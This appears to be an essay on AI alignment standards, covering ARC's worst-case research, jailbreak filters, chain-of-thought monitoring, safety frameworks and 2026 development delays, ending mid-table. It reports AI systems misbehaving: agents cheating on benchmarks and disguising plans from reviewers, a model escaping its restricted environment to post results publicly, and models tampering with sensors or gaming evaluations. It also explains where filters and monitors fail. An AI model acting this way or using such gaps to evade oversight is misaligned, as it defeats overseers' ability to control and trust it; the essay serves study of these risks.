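In the comments under *Returning to ARC*, one reader called the plan a bet on P = NP. Christiano replied that the plan might well fail but had little to do with P = NP, though he didn't say why. One difference is that P = NP would let people quickly find any solution they could quickly check. ARC only needs to find explanations for structures that training has already found, and it can spend about as long as the training did.

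### When two causes look the same

Even a complete record of training might not be enough if no efficient test can distinguish a good outcome from a faked one. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this possibility with a test for whether a number is prime.

The Fermat test picks a random number *a* smaller than *n* and finds the remainder when *a*ⁿ is divided by *n*. If *n* is prime, the remainder is always *a*. Nearly all other numbers fail within a few tries, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560 (561 − 1).

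Suppose people who know only this test ask an AI for a large prime with some extra property. If the property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, the AI may give them a Carmichael number. Similarly, people who ask for plans that make cameras show happy faces may get plans that tamper with the cameras. If no efficient test could distinguish these plans from ones that leave the cameras alone, the AI itself would in some sense not know which kind it had chosen, so it couldn't answer truthfully even if it were trying to. ARC wants to prevent this whether or not anyone calls it misalignment, because the AI could still disempower people.

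Better tests for primes exist. One checks for unexpected square roots of 1. If *n* is prime, 1 and *n* − 1 are the only numbers below *n* whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. But 67² = 4,489 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, so 561 can't be prime. Mathematicians had the Fermat test for a long time before they found a reliable quick test in the 1970s, and ARC knows of no automatic way to get from the Fermat test to a better one. Training might likewise find a network that works like the Fermat test without finding one that works like the better tests.

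ARC had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that nobody knows how to distinguish efficiently. Even so, it gave only about a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable in a sense strong enough to rule out tampering. That claim would have to hold for every possible computation, and ARC didn't consider its failure to find a counterexample very strong evidence for it.

If such indistinguishable mechanisms exist, they would undermine other alignment approaches as well as ARC's. Nobody could train a network to report tampering honestly, because no efficient reporter would exist. Interpretability tools would fail for the same reason. Debate and amplification might stay safe but become uncompetitive, since the best planners would use predictions that the judges couldn't interpret. In ARC's view, any method meant to work at every level of ability would then need an extra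 assumption about tampering or about how the best systems make decisions. But ARC also thought that developers might be able to manage the problem for a long time, perhaps even with fairly superhuman AI. The theorem ARC hopes for is therefore much more likely to be false than the next few generations of models are to be impossible to align.

### How often does training produce a bad model?

A failure story shows that a method could produce a dangerous model, but not how often it would. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris argues that the frequency is what matters at this stage, because gradient descent doesn't optimize for harm. If half of the models that training might find are aligned, developers have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. A misaligned model that they never create can't interfere with anything.

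Suppose a method produces a dangerous model once in 10,000 training runs. The chance that 100 runs produce at least one dangerous model is about 1%. Christiano's test would reject this method because of a single plausible story of how it fails, but a company might reasonably prefer it to the alternatives. It would be far more worrying if one in 10,000 of the plans available to a misaligned AI could get past its overseers, because the AI would search for that plan.

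Shlegeris applies this to an argument by Hubinger and colleagues that more paths lead to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment. They were saying that most of the models training can find are misaligned, not that training searches for deceptive ones. Someone who disagrees has to argue about the proportion of misaligned models, and neither having a failure story nor lacking one establishes that proportion.

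This weakens the worst-case demand when the only uncertainty is which model an indifferent training process will produce and developers have some independent reason to think bad models are rare. The demand still applies in full to the overseers of a model that may already be misaligned.

Developers can also raise the share of bad models without meaning to. Suppose 1,000 candidate models include ten schemers that pass every safety test, and only a tenth of the other 990 pass. If the developers discard every model that fails, they keep ten schemers and 99 others, so the share of schemers rises from 1% to about 9%.

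Christiano describes a similar effect in *Returning to ARC*. An AI that wanted to be used as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation. If a capable model happened to drift towards such a goal, training would reinforce the change. Researchers could also favour a model that is good at looking safe, without meaning to, if they kept adjusting their methods until the results looked better.

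This also makes the frequency hard to measure, since tests are worst at identifying the models that matter most. Christiano therefore still wants methods that would probably work even if competitive training reliably produces models that game it. He thinks most other approaches depend on such models becoming less common when developers adjust training in ways that don't reduce performance. That may be true, and Shlegeris's argument is a good reason to investigate it rather than assume it.

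### Looser versions of the standard

In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano wrote that the problem might be "almost possible", in which case researchers would only have to weaken their goals slightly. He and ARC have since relaxed or qualified the standard in several ways, some of which weaken it more than others.

The mildest change is to count only malign failures. This keeps the original purpose, which was never to prevent every mistake, since an unaligned competitor would make innocent mistakes too. It also makes the goal easier to define. A reader of *Returning to ARC* objected that alignment is a relation between a system, the people it serves, their intentions and the circumstances, so nobody could find it by analysing the system's computation alone. That is a serious problem for getting an AI to interpret every instruction well. It matters less for recognising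 that an AI has faked a video or disabled a log, although some kinds of manipulation will be hard to classify.

Accepting a bounded overhead gives up more. The 100% tax that ARC would accept fails Christiano's 2017 test, because alignment's share of the total cost would stay at one half. If the cost of training a given model halved every year, a developer who paid the tax would be about a year behind an equally well-funded rival who didn't. That is far better than having no method, and an agreement or regulation could offset the disadvantage. But the original purpose was to let careful developers compete without such help, which a method that permanently doubles costs doesn't do.

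ARC's mechanistic estimates change the other half of the standard, because the matching sampling principle concerns only average accuracy. ARC hopes the advice will make up for this. A trained network is very unusual compared with random ones, but it may be typical of some narrower family, which the advice would describe. In one approach ARC sketches, researchers would first find an estimator that works for any program that can't be quickly reproduced by a much shorter one. For any other program, they would use the shorter version as the advice.

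But the estimator has to use the advice without checking it. ARC considered having it check the advice, but concluded that this would multiply the running time by the number of parameters in the network. For a model with a trillion parameters, the estimate would take a trillion times as long, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible for anyone. ARC accepts unchecked advice partly because the algorithm producing it would have its own guarantee of accuracy, on average over training runs. This may still serve the purpose of the worst-case requirement for dangers that arise from what a network has learned, but it doesn't cover a rare training run on which the algorithm producing the advice goes wrong.

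Researchers can also add assumptions about the world. Christiano's 2017 version already assumed that people keep physical control of the hardware and the training process. If distinct mechanisms can't always be told apart, ARC suggests making sensors so numerous and secure that tampering with all of them is harder than doing the job properly. It points out that it is hard to imagine a human rebellion today succeeding without leaving a trace. People would only need enough evidence to settle an argument about whether a particular set of recordings might be fake, even if the sensors didn't always detect a takeover. They could also be very cautious and reject anything suspicious.

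ARC has two worries about this. First, a successful takeover could erase every record afterwards, so the method depends heavily on what the AI has learned to treat as a sensor reading. Second, if the most capable AI systems all wanted to tamper with the sensors, only the balance of physical power would stop them, which seems unstable. A more modest version would make the sensors just secure enough that random actions can't fool them. An AI could then tamper with them only deliberately, and people might be able to detect the attempt.

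An assumption like this serves the original purpose only if people can check that it is true and keep it true under competitive pressure. Physical control already looks less secure than it did in 2017. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano mentions a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get reward. He sees no important conceptual difference between that and a much smarter model trying to take over a government.

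### Running out of time

Christiano's own figures give the most support to the claim that nobody will find a method in time. For example, he gives ARC a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. But that figure covers one organisation and one plan, and he thinks it more likely than not that people won't need a new method by then. He gives a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods will "break down" by then, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. Getting such work safely is roughly what the combined standard requires in practice, so his estimate implies a 70 to 80% chance that existing methods will meet it for that long, at least in principle. He adds that developers could still fail by using them badly.

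If existing methods break down, Christiano expects that efforts to slow AI down would gain months or years rather than decades. People would spend much of that time on immediate threats, and AI might still be poor at the conceptual research they needed, so he wants to do some of the thinking in advance. He thinks his 2016 description of future AI fits the systems of 2026 well, and he expects less change between now and broadly superhuman AI than in the past ten years. This is his answer to the common objection that researchers can't design a method for systems that don't exist yet. ARC also expects language models to automate more and more of its technical work, which could speed up the search for a method, although the same models are speeding up the development of more capable AI.

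### What would a proof of impossibility be worth?

Christiano would also count a clear explanation of why alignment is impossible in the worst case as a victory. In *My research methodology*, he wrote that if his search for a method fails, researchers will probably have identified some simple situations in which egregious misalignment feels inevitable. They could use these cases to identify which extra facts about the world a working method has to rely on, then run experiments to check whether those facts hold. No such case had been found when he wrote, which made him slightly more optimistic that a method exists.

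One reader compared his approach to advice from Nancy Lynch, a computer scientist known for impossibility results about networks of computers. She and her colleagues often worked on an impossibility proof until they got stuck, then looked for an algorithm for the same task, and kept switching. She warned against working only on the proof, because the task might turn out to be possible. The obfuscation argument has been useful in this way by giving researchers a strong reason not to rely on reading trained neural networks, and ARC has responded by trying to explain them while they train.

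The same reader asked whether a result could show that a particular kind of AI is bound to be misaligned and that people should therefore avoid building it. The result would have to be about models that training actually produces. A contrived network that no competitive method can check is useful to ARC, which wants methods that work in every case, but it gives a company little reason to change its plans. If researchers could show that ordinary training leads to deceptive models, and that no competitive change to the training prevents this, governments would have a much stronger case for restricting that kind of training.

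## What do AI companies accept in place of a worst-case guarantee?

AI companies have to decide now what to train and release, though no one has found a method that is both competitive and worst-case robust or proved that none exists. They have mostly chosen to stay competitive without a worst-case guarantee. They use safety measures whose overhead they can measure and accept, test the resulting models on samples of inputs, and monitor deployed models for failures the tests missed.

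### What alignment training cost the first assistants

In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic made one of the first measurements of how alignment techniques affect a model's abilities. They gave language models a long prompt showing how a helpful, honest and harmless assistant talks, and also trained models to behave as if the prompt were always there. The larger models behaved better and lost no significant ability.

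OpenAI's researchers found a clearer cost in 2022 when they built InstructGPT. Training on human preferences made the model worse at several standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage and translating French into English. They won most of this back by mixing some of the original training into the new training. In simplified form, the model learned to maximise

average reward − β × (drift from the starting model) + γ × (average log-probability of ordinary text)

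The reward predicts how much human raters will like an answer. The second term keeps the model close to where it started, and the third encourages it to keep predicting ordinary text well. Adding the third term worked better than raising β, and raters liked the answers about as much as before.

These were all averages over typical requests. Companies have since started paying people to attack their safeguards, which gives stronger evidence, at least about the attacks people try.

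### Filters that became cheap

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The filters are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) described a first version with two filters, one checking the user's prompt and the other checking the model's answer as it appears. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The filters increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real requests, which made them hard to deploy widely.

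In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first made the system more robust and then reduced the compute it needed. The two older filters checked the question and the answer separately, so they could miss an answer that looks harmless on its own. The new "exchange" filter reads both together. Paid testers then looked for serious vulnerabilities. A vulnerability counted as serious if a single attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

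| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computing cost (exchange filter = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | about 67 |
| Exchange filter | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 100 |
| Two-stage exchange filter | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | about 19 |

The counts are small. If the exchange filter had been no better than the older pair, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time by luck. The two-stage version had the same vulnerability rate as the exchange filter over many more queries, so the improvement is probably real.

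Much of the saving comes from examining only some conversations closely. In the two-stage version, a small model screens everything and passes about a tenth to a larger model, which decides what to block. The small model costs about a third as much per conversation, so the pair costs roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the larger one on everything. Many false alarms from the small model are acceptable because they only send conversations to the larger model.

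The final version replaces the small model with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model already produces while writing its answer, which adds almost no computation. The whole system uses a fortieth as much compute as the exchange filter. When Anthropic ran it alongside real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 500 in a million, compared with 3,800 for the first version. Wrongful refusals must be slightly fewer, since some flagged requests are presumably dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues give the saving relative to their own exchange filter, but if the original 23% is the right starting point, the overhead has fallen to somewhat under 1%.

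After more than 1,700 hours of attacks on this version, no tester had found a method that reliably drew detailed answers to all eight questions. This is good evidence that it resists attackers with similar skill and patience, but weaker evidence that no such method exists. For example, paid testers also found no complete jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

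Bypassing the filters may also make the model less capable. Two attacks on the older filters cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, respectively, so an attacker who used either one would have had a weaker model to work with. The gap between the two results suggests that a better attack could reduce accuracy less.

All of this concerns misuse. The filters look for a known kind of content that a person is trying to obtain, so they would miss a model sabotaging a company's code. They also depend on small models recognising what a larger one is writing. That seems to work when people disguise their requests or phrase them as riddles, but deliberate concealment by a capable model would be much harder to detect.

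### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

To catch misbehaviour by the model itself, companies rely heavily on reading its reasoning. Modern models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a second model can monitor it for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports 13 evaluations of how well this works. In some, the researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint changed the answer. In others, they already know which steps a solution requires, or whether the model cheated, and check whether the monitor can work this out from the reasoning.

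Monitors that read the reasoning did far better than those given only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Larger models tended to be harder to monitor than smaller ones of the same ability. A larger model does more computation for each word it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

A developer can therefore make a system easier to monitor by using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires the monitorability tax. As a hypothetical example, a large model might write 1,000 words of reasoning at 10 units of computation per word, while a small one needs 7,000 words at 2 units per word to do equally well. The small model uses 14,000 units instead of 10,000, a tax of 40%, and the monitor has seven times as much to read. A developer that can't use more computation can accept a slightly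 less capable model instead. OpenAI found that such a model could be far easier to monitor for the same computation.

OpenAI trained each size of model only once, measured ability on mathematics, science and coding, and did not count users' extra waiting time. It wrote that accepting the tax "may become necessary" as models improve and the stakes rise, so as of December 2025 it had measured the tax but had not adopted it as a rule. OpenAI has since added monitorability results to the public reports on several of its models and released data and code so that other developers can do the same.

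A readable chain of thought is useful only while models keep writing down what matters. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to repeat whatever earns reward, could gradually change that. OpenAI saw no meaningful decline in monitorability over two large training runs, but two runs can't rule out a decline at greater scale. Monitorability was also very low in one test of whether a model's reasoning shows that it is trying to please the user.

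Running the monitors also takes computation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computation being monitored, with large differences between kinds of work. Like Anthropic's filters, the system works in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computation to examine the reasoning and the whole sequence of actions. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the work.

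In August 2026 the system covered training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and all tool use by the newer Astra. OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its total computation this work used, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so the overhead for the whole company is unclear. If the share was a quarter, the 20% overhead would be 5% of the company's total. A spokesperson said that the 20% figure reflected internal research and that customers would not pay for it.

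If the overhead stayed at 20%, monitoring would make up about 17% of the cost of the monitored work however powerful the models became. Because that share would stay constant, monitoring would fail Christiano's 2017 test. A 20% overhead is also twice the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a language model. OpenAI evidently considers the overhead worth paying in research on its most dangerous models, where no customer can switch to a cheaper supplier.

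### Fixing failures that have a benchmark

In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried to automate the repair of misaligned models. They set teams of five AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to work on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. They then saw their score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

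Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the score for each was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% on a benchmark had closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is low if a method makes little progress on any one of them. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 2% on the third, the ordinary average is 61%, but the geometric mean is 25%. If the third benchmark doesn't improve at all, the geometric mean is zero.

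The researchers treated competitiveness as a pass-or-fail test. They tested each repaired model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 prompts containing precise instructions. They rejected the method if the repaired model's confidence interval on any of the three sets was entirely below the original model's.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also did better than the untrained models on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on every failure the researchers had proposed ideas for. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost around $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so companies have an obvious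 reason to use agents.

The ability test was lenient. With 200 prompts and a score near 70%, each confidence interval extends about 6 percentage points either way, so a model could lose about 12 points before the intervals separated. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check "rules out a collapse" and doesn't certify that ability is unchanged. The ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. Each fall was small enough to be chance, but if the repairs had made no difference and the cases were independent, the probability of ten falls out of ten would be about one in a thousand. The cases aren't fully independent, because the models all answered the same prompts. A loss of 10 points at following instructions would be a serious drawback in a commercial assistant.

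In a test closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet could change the model only by creating training data. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet used about 2,400 examples, hundreds of times fewer than some published training pipelines use. The researchers also rejected any solution that made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests or to notice that it was being tested.

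The method needs a benchmark to improve on, so it can't address failures that nobody has measured. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures first among its possible weaknesses. They also note that the agents might cheat. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. The agents mostly reran the same training, hoping for a luckier score, though some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the reported results came from cheating, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

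### How much assurance do the safety frameworks require?

The largest developers publish frameworks that set out when a model is too dangerous to train or release without further protection, but none requires anything like a proof covering every input. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with High capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model with Critical capability must meet the same standard during development. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

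OpenAI (2026) still described this framework in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that in September Astra became the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity, which meant stronger safeguards before release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, later that month. But "sufficiently" has no numerical definition, and employees of the company that wants to release the model decide what is sufficient.

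Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used similar standards. In its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that before it deployed models able to do much of its own research, it would make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires a safety case before the general release of a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability, and an internal body decides whether the case is adequate. The non-profit Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, partly for a "comparatively established safety framework". The index ranks companies against each other, so the best of them could still be far from safe.

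All three companies have also allowed for rivals being less careful. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might lower its requirements if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. Before making such a change, it would have to confirm that the release had happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar provision, on the grounds that its own contribution to the danger would by then be small. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry needed. Google DeepMind wrote in early 2025 that its adoption of the protections in its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar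 ones.

These clauses are roughly what the two-developer example would predict. In the range of taxes where developers need to coordinate, it makes sense for each to promise to be careful as long as the other is. The promise can also support cooperation by giving the other a reason not to defect. But the level of protection then depends on the least careful company able to build a comparable model. OpenAI's condition that it stay somewhat safer than that company limits the damage, but requires little if that company has almost no safeguards.

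### From frameworks to safety cases

OpenAI began to ask for more structured evidence in September 2026, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that Buhl and colleagues sketched for debate. For now, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate.

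The company described its current practice in November, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model passes through three stages, and at each one a safety review has to approve both the model and its safeguards before it moves on. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives a detailed account of what OpenAI relies on at each stage:

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protection |
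|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers with no internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | OpenAI's own messages, code and systems, and the internet | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Wherever customers use it | Alignment, filters and investigation afterwards |

OpenAI isolates models during research because, given the current state of the science, it can't rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Researchers can use a central control system to stop a model's output within 35 seconds, even if the program they are running has no stop function of its own.

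Yet alignment becomes more important at the next stage, when the model leaves isolation and can change the company's own code. To stay competitive, OpenAI has to allow this at some point and trust the model more, because an isolated model is safe but not very useful. Much therefore depends on the review before isolation ends. According to 日本時事新聞, that review includes tests for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays of recorded coding sessions to see how the new model would behave. Replays are about as realistic as testing gets, but they are still average-case evidence, drawn from work that earlier models did.

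### A failure that the tests missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on hard problems for very long periods. OpenAI gave some staff limited access to the model, which then behaved in ways that none of the existing tests had revealed. In one case, a user told it to share results only inside the company, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they met the same barrier.

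The earlier models' good record was therefore weak evidence of how the new one would behave. They may have caused fewer problems only because they were less persistent. Some of the new model's actions also looked acceptable when a monitor considered them one at a time, but were a problem as a sequence.

OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

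OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so developers should release models gradually, watch them closely and be ready to withdraw them. This policy is sensible when the stakes are low, as they were when the model posted its results on the wrong website. It also produced better safeguards than anyone would have designed beforehand. But if a failure can't be undone, developers would learn from it too late. The replays can't show much about such failures either, because OpenAI made them from failures it had already noticed.

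### How long will current methods work?

The best argument for what companies do is that it demonstrably improves the models people use now. Anthropic's filters went from a noticeable expense to a minor one in about a year, and became harder to bypass. Monitors catch misbehaviour that tests miss. A company that refused to release anything without a worst-case guarantee would have released nothing, and its customers would have gone to a competitor with weaker safeguards. Developers also learn things from real systems that a theorist imagining failures could easily get wrong.

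Christiano agrees with much of this. In *Returning to ARC* he praises current alignment research and says existing methods will probably hold up until broadly superhuman AI, with a 20 to 30% chance that they break down first. He adds that developers could push these methods much harder than they do, which he considers one of the main arguments against spending his own time on ARC's project.

His worry is that the methods may all fail together. He sorts most current research into three kinds, each with its own weak point:

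- Some researchers study how details of training affect what a model learns, so that they can steer it towards good behaviour. This won't help if every sufficiently capable model ends up gaming its training whatever the details.
- Others monitor and restrict models so that an attempted takeover would fail. Even optimists expect this to stop working once people can't recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out to them.
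- A third group tries to detect misalignment. Detection tells developers that they have a problem, but they may then have nothing to fix it with except the first two kinds of work.

The main exception he sees is ambitious research on the insides of networks, which he groups with ARC's own. A model that understands its training and its overseers better than the overseers understand it could defeat every layer of protection, so having several layers is less reassuring than it would be if these weak points were independent. Three independent layers that each fail 25% of the time would all fail together less than 2% of the time. If such a model could defeat all three, the chance of losing them all is much closer to 25%.

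Christiano treats breakdown and takeover as separate events. A breakdown might not lead to a takeover, because people might find a new method after the old ones fail, or agree not to build AI they can't control. A takeover could also happen without a breakdown, if people had adequate methods but used them badly. He says his overall probability of an AI takeover is similar to his probability of breakdown, partly by coincidence. If both were 25%, and half of all breakdowns led to a takeover, then about one in six futures without a breakdown would also end in takeover. Half of the total risk would then come from companies using workable methods badly, so careful engineering would matter as much as new theory.

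One commenter under the post thought even this gave current methods too much credit. The commenter argued that modern systems already fail to do what people intend, so it was unclear what it would mean for the methods to keep working. Christiano replied that he was talking about takeover, and that existing systems won't take over.

The commenter also objected more broadly that the methods companies deploy hardly count as alignment techniques. Most of the work consists of building reinforcement learning tasks loosely associated with good behaviour, and the resulting models act much as one would expect if their developers had trained them only to be useful. The commenter pointed out that different companies' models had been involved in the recent security incidents at roughly similar rates, although the companies had invested very different amounts in alignment. Supervision was also so poor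 that developers took weeks to notice their models breaking into other companies' systems.

The comparison between companies would be strong evidence if it held up, but the commenter gave no figures, and companies differ in how they use their models and in how many incidents they find and disclose. The automated repairs at Anthropic are some evidence on the other side, because fairly modest training reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour and the improvement carried over to tests the agents had never seen. But those were short tests of known failures, so they can't show whether the same training would restrain a model that works unsupervised for days.

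Christiano answered that he does count adjusting the training tasks, training on documents about the intended behaviour, and monitoring a model's traffic. He has in mind changing parts of the training that don't affect competitiveness and learning how those changes affect the model's behaviour in new situations. He said he was sure he put a higher probability on such changes helping than the commenter did. The commenter still thought the case for reaching aligned superintelligence this way was "very weak", but agreed it wasn't impossible.

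## Could developers accept slower or weaker AI instead?

AI companies could hold to a high standard of safety instead of settling for average-case evidence, and accept AI that arrives later, does less or costs more than a careless rival's. Some critics want this, and OpenAI and Anthropic both tried small versions of it in the autumn of 2026.

### How competitive does a safe method have to be?

MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, calls for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. If he is right that nobody can yet sketch a safe design, developers can't make such AI safe however much speed or capability they give up, and lowering the alignment tax won't help until someone finds an alignment method that works.

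The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, asks for less. He wants to avoid a loss of control, in which AI systems that nobody meant to seek power end up dominating the planet, and to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. Developers solve the problem, in his sense, if they achieve both goals, build superintelligent agents, and can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities. If they avoid losing control but give up the benefits, he calls the outcome a "costly non-failure", which he would accept if necessary but does not prefer. A successful halt would count as one unless people found the benefits some other way, for instance with narrower AI systems.

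Carlsmith's definition leaves out "fully competitive safety", the ability to keep building more powerful systems safely while keeping up with extremely incautious rivals. That is close to Christiano's 2017 requirement. Carlsmith thinks "adequately competitive safety" is enough, which means a safety tax low enough that nobody loses control, given the rivals that actually exist. If a safe method takes a year longer than an unsafe one, it is adequate when the nearest careless rival is two years behind, but perhaps not when the rival is a month behind. The acceptable tax can also rise, because most developers have their own reasons to avoid losing control. Better information about the danger, or safety techniques that a careful developer shares, could make a careless one slow down.

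Carlsmith also relaxes the scalability requirement. A method needn't work for every later system, because the first safe superintelligent agents could help people make the next ones safe, or warn them that this isn't possible. But he admits that one developer could solve the problem as he defines it and still be too late. A rival's AI might already be out of control, or the careful developer might have too little power to affect what happens.

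Christiano doubts that any such plan could hold dangerous AI back for long. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that delaying uncontrollable AI by four years would be very challenging, even after dramatic evidence of severe risk, and that he thinks such a delay is less likely than not. He doesn't argue against preparing for longer delays. But if a delay ends before anyone has a better method, developers will need one they can use without falling behind competitors, which is the problem he set in 2017.

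### What Christiano and Alfour expected

In their December 2022 discussion, Christiano and Alfour estimated how much developers would give up. Christiano expected alignment to receive 5 to 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked, while Alfour expected 1 to 5%. Christiano thought concern would delay AI by three to six months if the risks looked significant but rather subtle, and by one to two years in his median pessimistic scenario. He expected longer delays to face institutional, political and social obstacles. Alfour agreed about the delays, largely because the leading AI companies were themselves worried.

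Alfour and Christiano disagreed more about what the money would achieve. Alfour thought funders could hardly tell useful alignment work from useless work, or from spending to save face after a small accident. Christiano predicted that Alfour would look at the money and say it wasn't going to real alignment.

They also disagreed about what evidence would persuade a company to slow down. Christiano hoped for experiments in which a model obeys a weak overseer until it is capable enough to disable the overseer, with no failed attempts first. He thought these experiments, together with tests suggesting that a real takeover had some chance of success, would convince the large developers. He didn't expect many failed takeovers, but he expected other failures prominent enough to seem relevant. Alfour thought that people would dismiss laboratory results because the system already in use looked harmless,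 and that a dangerous system in the real world would wait to act until it was likely to succeed. One of the outcomes Christiano feared most was that people would accept the risk was real, find it hard to fix or measure, and delay only a little.

### The delays of 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company describes the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

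Anthropic's delay is longer and did not follow an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, its chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow down but rejected a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

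Anthropic decided that it needed better alignment and security before training its next generation of models, so it postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would postpone pretraining further if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to alignment and other safety projects. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards can keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

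Amodei's other measure concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors without human help. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is an experiment and could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants a law that requires every company to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and lets an agency extend the wait.

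The AI Futures Project, a research group that models how AI might develop, estimated how much time these steps would gain. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the median results:

| Step | Status | Length | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in training and evaluation | Finished | 11 days | No estimate |
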